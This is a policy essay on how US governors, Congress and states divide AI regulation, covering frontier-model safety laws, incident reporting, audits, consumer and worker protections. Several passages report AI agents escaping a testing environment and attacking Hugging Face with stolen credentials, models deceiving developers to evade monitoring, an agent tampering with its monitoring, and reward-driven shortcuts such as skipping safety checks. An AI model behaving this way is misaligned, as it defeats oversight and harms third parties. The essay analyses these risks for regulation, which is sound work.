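Expertise is less useful when a company's interests differ from the public's. KSL reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind have all called for a global slowdown in AI development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going even if all would prefer to slow down. A binding rule would remove the pressure from American rivals, but not from Chinese ones. This is a strong argument for public control because it holds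 even if the executives are competent and sincere.

It also matters which part of government has the power. On the day Cox published his letter, Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." A president is human and elected, so this too would be a kind of public control. But voters have little basis for judging the president's use of that power if they cannot see it.

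In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates object to a confidential White House process for reviewing frontier models before wider deployment. They warn that whoever runs the process could restrict the public's access to a model, and that sharing the terms only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. If Congress wanted public control that voters could judge, it would have to publish the standards and let companies challenge decisions in court.

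States can influence AI development indirectly by restricting the data centers that AI companies need. Cox and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, have both cracked down on data center development, according to the Associated Press. But a company that cannot build in Utah may build in Nevada, and refusing it land does not make its models safer.

### Policies that meet one meaning and fail another

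Because the three kinds of control are independent, a government can honestly claim to have kept humans in control while leaving large gaps:

| Policy | Human review | Operator control | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, before an insurer refuses care | No, it requires no way to stop the software | No, it governs insurers and not developers |
| A developer's reliable off switch, if no law requires one | No | Yes | No, the company decides when to use it |
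| Trump's accord with AI executives | No | Only if a company chooses to provide it | No |
| Federal clearance before a model's release | No | Only if the agency makes it a condition | Yes |

An insurer in California could obey SB 1120 in every case while using a model that its developer could not reliably stop. The patient with the broken hip would get her review, but that would not stop an agent from attacking another company's computers. Conversely, a federal agency could approve a model as safe, and an insurer could then use it to refuse care to thousands of people without involving a doctor.

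Two kinds of control can conflict. Suppose a developer installs a cutoff that automatically halts an agent as soon as it tampers with its monitoring. A strict rule that a person must approve every important decision would forbid the cutoff, because it acts within a second and without approval. Yet the cutoff strengthens the operator's control, because a person might take minutes to notice the tampering. A sensible law would let machines stop other machines automatically but require a person's approval to restart them.

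The governors' first principle fits some of these meanings better than others. Human review concerns the use of AI, so it falls to the states. Public control over frontier models concerns development, which the governors mostly assign to the federal government. Operator control involves both levels of government. Indiana could require a hospital to be able to switch off a diagnostic system and work without it. But if the system keeps making the same mistake, the hospital usually cannot retrain the model, so the developer has to correct it. To guarantee that correction, a state would have to regulate the developer, which the governors propose to leave mostly to the federal government.

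## Advanced models: what the governors assign to Washington

The governors' first principle, as Stanciuc paraphrases it, makes the federal government responsible for the national and international risks of developing AI and leaves states to govern its use. There are good reasons for this division. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so a dangerous flaw can reach Indiana and Maryland on the same day. Some evidence about these flaws, such as how much a model helps a novice build a weapon, is sensitive, and federal agencies are better equipped than state agencies to handle it. An insurer's use of the same model to judge claims is a more local matter, and states have regulated insurers for well over a century.

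Some activities are hard to assign to either level of government, though. Developers use their own unreleased models to write code and do research. This is use in the ordinary sense, but an agent that escapes during such work poses the kind of risk the governors want Washington to handle. Illinois covers this case in its new law on frontier models, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The version the state Senate passed requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The published accounts of the governors' principles do not assign internal use to either the states or Washington.

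### Independent evaluations

The governors want someone other than the developer to check advanced models for safety. A social media post that Charles reproduces describes this as a request for "independent evaluations or audits," but the two are different checks. An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. A developer with a weak safety plan could follow it, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

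DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. But the auditor's main task under the bill is to judge whether the developer has complied with the law and its own published safety plan, and the auditor does not have to test the model.

The Illinois rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a more lenient one the next year. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could shop around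 for better ones.

A government laboratory would not depend on developers for its income. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested some models under voluntary agreements with their developers. To test every frontier model, it would need a larger budget and would have to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they were testing.

California is trying a mixture of the two. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom recently signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a framework for private organizations to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If the state can remove auditors from the registry for being lenient with clients, they will have a reason to be strict even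 though the developers pay them.

The published accounts of the governors' request do not name an evaluator or say when the evaluation would take place. The timing may matter more, because a test shortly before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as an agent breaking out of the developer's computers months earlier. California's November recommendations call for independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, which would cover that earlier period. This would cost more than a single test, because a model changes during training and an evaluator would have to repeat the work. It would also give outsiders access to some of a company's most valuable secrets.

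### Incident reports

The governors also want developers to report "serious security breaches and safety incidents," in Stanciuc's words. The Illinois bill is more specific about what counts as serious. A developer must report four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
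- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior

A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California's definitions are almost the same.

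Under these definitions, if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would usually not have to report it until someone got hurt. The governors' phrase "serious security breaches" seems to cover the theft itself, so on this point they ask for more than the state laws require.

It is also unclear whether the state definitions cover the breakouts that led many officials to demand action. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) recounts the best known of them. On July 16, Hugging Face reported that an unknown party was attacking it. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own agents, which had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries, so only the item on deception could apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents hacked their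 way out without deceiving anyone at the company. A regulator might answer that hiding an escape is a kind of deception, but the developer first decides whether to report.

In that case the victim also noticed the attack before the developer identified its source, and a developer cannot report an escape it has not detected. Illinois partly solves this problem by letting members of the public file reports too, so a company in Hugging Face's position could alert the state itself.

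The published accounts do not name a recipient for the reports, but governors have reason to want copies because state emergency agencies would have to respond if an AI system shut down a hospital or a water plant. Illinois officials may forward incident reports to the federal government. If Congress replaces the state reporting systems with a federal one, governors could know less than they do now unless Congress also requires federal officials to share reports with states.

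The public would learn little under the Illinois law, which exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2029. Companies may be more candid if their reports are confidential, and a detailed report could help attackers before the developer has fixed the problem. But other developers need to know what went wrong to avoid repeating it. A federal law could satisfy both concerns by delaying publication until the problem is fixed.

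### The California, New York and Illinois laws

Three states already require much of what the governors want from Congress. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December and rewrote it in 2026 to resemble California's law more closely. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Ziosi and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify." Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims.

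Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws and finds the same basic template in each:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
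| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and reports on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan and reports on new models, report incidents | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
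| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Largest fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |

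If a case like Hugging Face's had counted as an incident, a developer that took a week to tell the state would have complied with California's law but broken the laws in New York and Illinois, which set shorter deadlines. Three days may be too short to find the cause, but Illinois lets a developer file a brief first report and amend it later.

The fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A $3 million fine is 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the fines, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Publicity probably gives the laws more force than the fines do, since a company that breaks its published safety plan risks its reputation with customers and investors.

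Because developers sell the same models everywhere, laws in three large states affect the whole country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework." This was partly intentional. Capitol News Illinois reports that Pritzker, before signing the bill, said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

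The similarity of the three laws weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier models. It also gives supporters of preemption a better argument. California, New York and Illinois are home to only about a fifth of Americans, and voters in other states have no say in what those three legislatures require. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules for frontier models, but not for it to remove the state rules without replacing them.

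### Whether the governors' line protects these laws

All three laws apply to a company because of the computing power it used to train a model. They therefore regulate development, which the governors' first principle assigns to Washington. If Congress used the governors' division of authority as its test for preemption, these laws would be among the first preempted. The discussion draft behind Obernolte's Great American AI Act would preempt them for three years by barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

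Defenders of the state laws can read the principle differently, since it does not ask states to stop regulating development. The federal and state governments can regulate the same conduct, as they do with pollution and securities fraud. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, states would keep the flexibility "to protect people" as well as to govern use, and a law meant to prevent mass deaths protects people. Charles adds that the governors will judge any attempt at preemption by the association's standing Principles of Federalism.

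This reading is possible, but it would be the weaker one in a fight over a bill. A supporter of preemption could point to a bipartisan group of governors who assigned development to Washington. California's defenders would have to rely on a general phrase about flexibility that the governors limited to the states' own responsibilities. The principles therefore concede more of these laws than they protect. None of the Council's four leaders governs California, New York or Illinois, so the concession would have little effect on their own states.

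The concession's importance depends on what Congress replaces the state laws with. A weak federal law would leave the country with less protection than it has now, but a strong one might be better than all three state laws, because federal evaluators could use classified information and the law would apply wherever a developer was based.

Congress would also lose a chance to see how the state laws work. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can give federal lawmakers real-world evidence, but the state's SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, and a three-year override that took effect early in 2027 would delay them until 2030. The evidence would be useful even to people who dislike heavy regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right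 starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The state laws contain a better basis for a deal. New York and Illinois, like California, let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead, and Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. The governors could have asked Congress to override state frontier laws only with federal rules at least as strict, which would have given them something in return for giving up authority over development. The published accounts of the principles mention no such condition.

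### Maryland's framework and the attorneys general's appeal

Moore's own plans for Maryland do not fit neatly into this split between federal and state roles. The framework he laid out in September aims partly to regulate frontier developers, as Curi reports, and one of its priorities is to hold companies responsible for releasing dangerous models. Two months later he announced principles that assign the national risks of AI development to the federal government.

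The two positions are consistent if Moore sees state rules for developers as a stopgap until Congress passes its own. He could, since he presented the Maryland framework as a response to the lack of federal guardrails. But the stopgap would fail if Congress overrode state laws on development before setting its own standards, and the principles, as reported, do not specify that the standards should come first. Maryland's priority on dangerous releases also falls close to the line between development and use, because a company releases a model after developing it but before customers begin to use it.

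The attorneys general who wrote to Congress the same month instead wanted Washington and the states to share oversight of developers. ABC News counted 23 states in its headline, but its list of signers includes the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia, and American Samoa. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts in the field and backed by consistent benchmarks. They also asked Congress to preserve "states' ability to oversee the industry," according to the Illinois Attorney General.

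They had a specific reason to focus on development. AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes and penalizes its failures. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, a model may learn shortcuts that nobody wants, such as stealing a password. The attorneys general blamed this practice for the breakouts. That explanation may be too simple, because developers can also penalize reckless behavior in training. But if they are broadly right, rules on use cannot remove the cause, because a hospital that buys an agent doesn't control what the developer rewarded.

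The attorneys general of Maryland, North Carolina, Utah and Indiana all signed the letter against a moratorium in 2025, but of these four, only those of Maryland and North Carolina signed this call for federal safety rules. Oklahoma's attorney general was the only Republican among the 24 state attorneys general who signed it. Opposition to preemption has so far attracted more Republicans, which may explain why the Council kept its request to Congress general.

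### A chatbot rule that forces retraining

Some state laws would be hard to place on one side of the governors' line even if everyone accepted it. For example, a state rule that chatbots must not encourage users to harm themselves seems to govern use, because it concerns what happens when a resident talks to a chatbot. A company can often comply without changing the model, by adding a filter that checks each answer and blocks the dangerous ones.

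But a filter may not be enough. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 20 of every 1,000 risky conversations and the filter catches 90 percent of them, dangerous answers still reach users in 2 of every 1,000. If the state allows only 1 in 1,000, the company must build a better filter or have the model retrained. A small firm that rents its model from a larger developer cannot retrain it, so it would have to ask the developer to do so or change suppliers.

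The developer would probably sell the retrained model everywhere, since a separate version for one state would need its own testing and upkeep. One state's rule would then change the product nationwide, which critics of state regulation object to. But manufacturers of many products already follow the strictest state's rules, and few people would say that a state controls toy manufacturing because it limits lead in toys.

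Congress could best separate use from development by looking at what a state rule requires. A rule governs use if it sets a standard for how a product treats the state's residents, whatever engineering the company needs to meet that standard. It governs development if it tells a developer how to train, test or secure a model regardless of who uses it. Under this test the chatbot rule would survive, but most of SB 53 would not. Treating any rule that forces retraining as a regulation of development would be a poor test, because the state's authority would depend on how good filters were that year and developers would have a reason not to improve them.

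### A damages suit over a model's design

A lawsuit can change how a company builds a model without any new state rule. Suppose a hospital's AI agent skips a safety check on a medication order to finish sooner, and a patient gets the wrong dose. The patient could sue the developer in state court for selling a defective product. In many states, the patient would have to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. For an AI model, the safer design would often be different training, such as penalizing the agent for skipping checks.

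The harm came from one hospital's use of the model, but the jury has to judge how the developer built it. If the jury awards damages, the court does not order the developer to retrain the model, though a developer that expects more suits will probably retrain it anyway.

American courts have sometimes treated such suits as regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue under state law over the design of a heart catheter that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, because damages would impose a state "requirement" that federal law barred. If Congress barred state requirements on AI development in similar words, the patient in Charlotte might also lose the right to sue. Unlike the catheter, general-purpose AI models do not go through federal review, so the patient could lose the state's protection and get nothing in its place.

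States have so far treated liability as their own to decide. SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue, so they must rely on older law. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Moore, by contrast, wants to hold companies responsible for releasing dangerous models.

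The strongest case for a federal limit is a lawsuit that seeks to stop AI development. On November 12, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt work on new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Those are general consumer laws, the kind even the White House would leave to the states. Yet if the groups won, a state court could stop companies from training models that people use in every state.

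Congress could separate the two cases by what a court may order. State courts could still make developers pay for injuries to residents, but only federal law could authorize an order to stop training a model. That would preserve the Charlotte patient's claim and let the federal government decide whether to halt training nationwide. But if Congress applied the same limit to state agencies, it would rule out part of what Newsom recommends, because California could no longer cap recursive self-improvement or order a developer to shut down a dangerous model during training.

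## Consumers: the state protections at stake

In the National Governors Association's announcement, Moore said governors must protect "our people – especially workers, consumers and our kids," but he did not specify what consumers need protection from. Cox had been more specific that February, when he cited Utah's updated energy laws. Nextgov reported that the laws allow new power production for very large users, mainly AI developers, and that Cox said this helps keep the cost of AI's electricity off other customers' bills.

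Most state consumer laws on AI deal with how companies use it on their customers. The governors defend state rules on the use of AI, but the published accounts of their principles don't mention any of these consumer laws by name, so their support for each law depends on whether it counts as a rule on use.

### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Cox signed Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024, and it took effect that May, according to Benesch's *Utah Generative AI Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2024). He also signed the Republican governors' 2025 letter to Congress, which defended the act's disclosure rule. No other law in this section has such clear support from one of the Council's leaders.

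The duty is narrower than the letter implied. Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) currently requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is AI only if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks, so a customer who doesn't ask may never find out. If someone messaging a furniture store about a return types "Am I talking to a person?", the store has to tell the truth. If the customer types "Is anyone there?", the store may not have to disclose that the chatbot is AI.

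Licensed professionals have a stricter duty. A therapist who uses AI to collect clients' health data or give them mental health advice must tell them so at the start, even if they don't ask. The distinction is sensible, because bad advice from a therapist's chatbot can do far more harm than a mistake about a product.

The legislature narrowed the disclosure rule in 2025, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes, but also gave businesses a reason to disclose more than it requires. The state will not pursue a business for breaking the rule if its chatbot clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it. Such a label costs little, and a business that uses one need not worry about how its chatbot interprets each customer's question.

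The original act had an expiration date, which the Utah Legislature extended in 2025 in the same bill that amended the disclosure rule. This is an example of the regular review that the governors call for in their fourth principle.

### Decisions on loans and other services

In 2024, Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI statute, which required companies to assess and reduce the risk that their software would discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of its "complex compliance regime," and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described the bill's support as broad and bipartisan.

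Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains the new law. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to a loan, insurance, health care, education, a job or an essential government service. Suppose a man in Pueblo applies for a car loan, and the lender's software gives him a low score because a data broker has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to his name. The law would work as follows:

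1. The lender must notify applicants that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. If it turns him down, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it.
3. He can ask to see the personal data behind the decision and have the false debt corrected.
4. He can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it.

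The last step matters because the law does not require the lender to correct the score itself. Without a new decision, the man could fix the error and still have no loan. But the lender owes him this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," so it may be able to refuse.

He also cannot sue the lender for breaking this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing the law, unless the company broke it knowingly or repeatedly. The privacy group EPIC points out that many industries most likely to use such software are exempt. Health providers and their business partners, for example, are largely outside the law, and insurers covered by Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms generally count as compliant.

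SB 26-189 mostly regulates the use of AI, so it fits the kind of law the governors defend. It also requires developers to give their business customers documents on a system's known limits and the categories of data they used to train it, but it does not regulate how they build it.

The law's reach will depend on rules that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, is still writing. Under his October draft, software is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. He has a point, because if a loan officer and a scoring program each judge 90 percent of applications correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will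 agree on 82 percent of them even if the officer never looks at the score.

But the draft lets a lender rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. It is reasonable to make the lender produce the records of that review, because the rejected applicant does not have them.

The draft would also require companies to list the sources of their data by name. Crenshaw wants them to list only categories, such as "public records," because tracing every upstream source could be impossible for a company that makes many decisions. A category would be little use to the man in Pueblo, who needs to know which broker has the false debt. Crenshaw's fallback is better for both sides, because a company would have to identify only the source that directly supplied the data, and the man could start there.

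A lawsuit may delay these protections. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing that law or its replacement. The order covers any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in early October. If the court has not ruled by January 1, Colorado companies will be required to give customers notices, but the state will not yet be able to punish companies that omit them.

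### Copied voices, faces and candidates

Utah also bars the use of someone's identity without permission in advertising, fundraising and endorsements. Alston & Bird reports that a 2025 act, SB 271, expanded the ban, which covers copies made with generative AI. If a car dealer in Ogden cloned a radio host's voice for a truck advertisement, the host could sue the dealer. Another act, on identity replication and defamation by AI, took effect in May 2026, according to Ungovr, an unofficial tracker of AI laws.

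Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 goes further by protecting everyone's voice, including simulations of it, and making companies liable for offering software whose main purpose is to copy people without their permission. In Nashville, the host could sue the maker of a voice-cloning app as well as the dealer. The maker of a general-purpose model would probably not be liable, because copying voices is only one of many things the model can do.

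In 2026 Minnesota also targeted toolmakers by banning technology that creates realistic nude images of real people. xAI, whose chatbot Grok can generate images, sued to block the ban, arguing that it violates free speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore did little to settle the free speech question. xAI has appealed, and the state can enforce the ban in the meantime (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026).

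The Tennessee and Minnesota laws cover people who use AI, such as a dealer who clones a voice, but they also restrict what a company may offer, so supporters of preemption could call them rules on development. The Republican governors' 2025 letter defended Arkansas's ban on using a person's likeness without consent, which suggests that likeness laws have support in both parties. The White House wants a federal approach to unauthorized digital replicas, with exceptions for protected expression, according to the National Governors Association's summary. Parody and news reporting often depend on imitating or showing real people, so a likeness law without such exceptions would be hard to defend in court.

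The same problem is worse for election laws, because political speech gets the strongest constitutional protection. Since 2024, Indiana has required a disclaimer on campaign material that contains a fabricated recording or image of a candidate. A group that pays for an AI-made clip of a candidate for sheriff promising to empty the county jail can still run it, but must disclose that the clip is artificial. If it doesn't, the candidate can sue. California tried to ban deceptive election fakes, and in 2025 a federal judge struck that law down in a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris.

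Indiana's rule governs a use of AI, but it fits the governors' list of protected groups less well than the other rules do. Moore named workers, consumers and children, and a voter deceived by a fake video may be none of these. The rule's defenders would have to rely on the first principle's broader phrase about protecting people.

### Prices based on personal data

Online stores can use a shopper's location, purchases or browsing history to estimate how much that person will pay. New York requires a store that sets a price this way to state next to the price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. For example, a store can offer headphones to one shopper for $42 and to another for $48 because of their browsing histories, but it has to show both of them the notice. The law mainly helps people who see the notice and check the price elsewhere.

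Colorado's new law requires more than disclosure but covers far fewer prices. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a customer can ask for corrections and human review if a company offers them much worse terms than it gives similar customers and those terms are likely to seriously limit their access to a service the law covers. An interest rate that makes a car loan unaffordable could qualify, but the price of headphones would not.

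Both laws regulate how businesses use software, so they fit the governors' class. The published accounts of the principles do not mention personalized prices.

### Who enforces these laws

| Law | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, AI disclosure | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for defying an order | In force since 2024 |
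| Colorado, automated decisions | Attorney general | Up to $20,000 per violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold when last reported in October |
| Utah, identity | The person copied | Damages | In force, with the latest changes from May 2026 |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | The person copied, a musician's record company, or prosecutors | Damages and lost profits, or a misdemeanor conviction | In force since July 2024 |
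| Minnesota, nude images | Attorney general | $500,000 per violation | In force since August 2026, while xAI appeals |
| Indiana, campaign material | The candidate shown | Damages | In force since 2024 |
| New York, personalized prices | Attorney general | Up to $1,000 per violation | In force since November 2025 |

The Colorado figure comes from ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

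Even small fines can add up, because an automated system repeats its mistakes. If the furniture store's chatbot told 400 customers that it was human, and the state counted each as a violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million. Laws that depend on private lawsuits have other weaknesses. The radio host has to hear the advertisement and pay for a lawyer, and damages awarded after an election don't restore the votes a candidate lost.

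### General consumer law and the suits against OpenAI

States can sometimes protect consumers from AI with older, more general laws. Every state bans some deceptive business practices, whatever technology a business uses. If the furniture store's chatbot promises a full refund and the store then refuses to pay, the customer may have a claim under these laws. Under the Utah Code, a business that breaks the consumer laws enforced by the state's consumer division cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement.

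Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travelers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also describe harms that can affect adults, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

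A deception case depends on whether what a company told its customers matched what it sold them. If ChatGPT gave a man dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, the state would generally have to show that OpenAI had made misleading safety claims that mattered to customers. The bad advice alone would not prove deception, and OpenAI could point to any warnings that its chatbot makes mistakes.

A law written for AI can avoid that argument by setting the duty in advance. To enforce Utah's disclosure rule, the state only has to show that a customer clearly asked and did not get an honest answer. But such a law covers only the problems legislators thought of. The man with the two medicines knew he was talking to a machine, so a disclosure rule would not have helped him. General consumer law can reach problems legislators did not anticipate, though usually only after someone has been hurt.

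The suits against OpenAI would probably survive the White House's proposed override, which spares general consumer laws, but Utah's disclosure rule might not. Businesses might regret that outcome, because a chatbot label is cheap and its legal effect is clear, while a ban on "deceptive" conduct leaves a company to guess how fifty attorneys general will judge its product.

### What the differences cost

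A clear label on every chat should satisfy the chatbot disclosure laws of both Utah and Maine. Utah requires a business to disclose its chatbot when a customer asks, and Maine requires it when the chatbot might mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. Businesses object that they have to track a different definition and write a different notice for each state, but for chatbot disclosure that objection is weak.

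Rules on automated decisions are harder to reconcile. Businesses must comply with California's from January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's law takes effect. California's rules apply when software replaces human judgment or nearly does, while Colorado's law applies when software materially influences a decision. A company whose employees consider a software-generated score but make the decision themselves could therefore be subject to Colorado's law but not California's rules. It would need a lawyer to determine which rules apply, and it might need a separate procedure for customers in Colorado.

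Good estimates of this cost are scarce. California's privacy agency first estimated that a package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules. But these figures measure the cost of one state's rules, much of which would remain if Congress adopted the same rules nationwide. They do not measure the extra cost of differences between states, which is the cost the patchwork argument depends on.

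Colorado has not supplied a figure either. Crenshaw complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of the cost of its rules, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after they are final. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also asked for more time. Weiser's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw answers that the promise does not bind later enforcement decisions, which is a reasonable worry because term limits force Weiser out of office in January, days after the law takes effect.

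States reply that their laws are careful responses to real harms such as fraud and invasions of privacy, as NASCIO and four other groups argued in their joint statement. Colorado's record partly supports this. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that companies warned the 2024 law would drive technology firms away from the state. The legislature rewrote the law without any order from Congress.

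Consumer groups think the state is still too lenient. At the October hearing on the draft rules, a lawyer for EPIC testified that many of the rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause. The repeal had already removed the duty to assess software for discrimination before using it. Under the new law, the man in Pueblo can challenge the stranger's debt on his record only after the lender has turned him down or offered him much worse terms.

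## Workers: job disruption, workplace rules and state training programs

The governors ask for two things for workers. The first is help for people whose jobs change or disappear, which is the third of the six principles as Stanciuc reports them. The second is a "voice" in how employers deploy technology, which is not among the six but which Moore mentioned in the National Governors Association's announcement. A state can provide the help by paying for training or benefits, without regulating anyone. Guaranteeing workers a voice usually requires regulating employers, so a federal ban on state AI rules would threaten it far more.

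### Who has lost work so far

Payroll records provide some of the clearest evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied monthly data through July 2025 from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in each before and after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones.

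That is a relative decline. For example, if the number of young people in the least exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, the number in the most exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 96. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

The economists adjusted for changes that affected a whole company, so a general hiring freeze cannot explain the gap. But the study was observational, so something else could have hurt young programmers in particular, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom. The economists found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies, which makes that explanation less likely. AI has improved a great deal since July 2025, so the effect may be larger now.

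Forecasts are a weaker guide. The consulting firm McKinsey told governors' advisors in March 2026 that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of US work hours, according to the National Governors Association's *AI and the Future of Work Roundtable*. McKinsey also said that AI would change tasks in nearly every occupation without eliminating jobs on a large scale. A World Economic Forum report expected all major trends, including AI, aging populations and trade disputes, to displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030, and it expected 170 million new jobs over the same period. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* attributes all 92 million losses to AI.

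If AI mainly hurts people at the start of their careers, much of the usual help will not reach them. A graduate who never gets a first programming job has not been laid off, and usually cannot claim unemployment benefits because eligibility depends on recent earnings.

### The roadmap and the RAISE US partnership

In January 2026 the National Governors Association (NGA) started a Working Group on AI and the Future of Work with McKinsey and the Center for Civic Futures. Its members are governors' advisors from more than 20 states, and their main task is to write a roadmap for current and incoming governors. In July, the NGA's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) still gave November as the roadmap's release date. The NGA had also planned a December meeting to unveil it.

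The National Governors Association's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* lists four planned parts:

- a description of AI technologies and their possible effects on work
- a survey of state and federal policy
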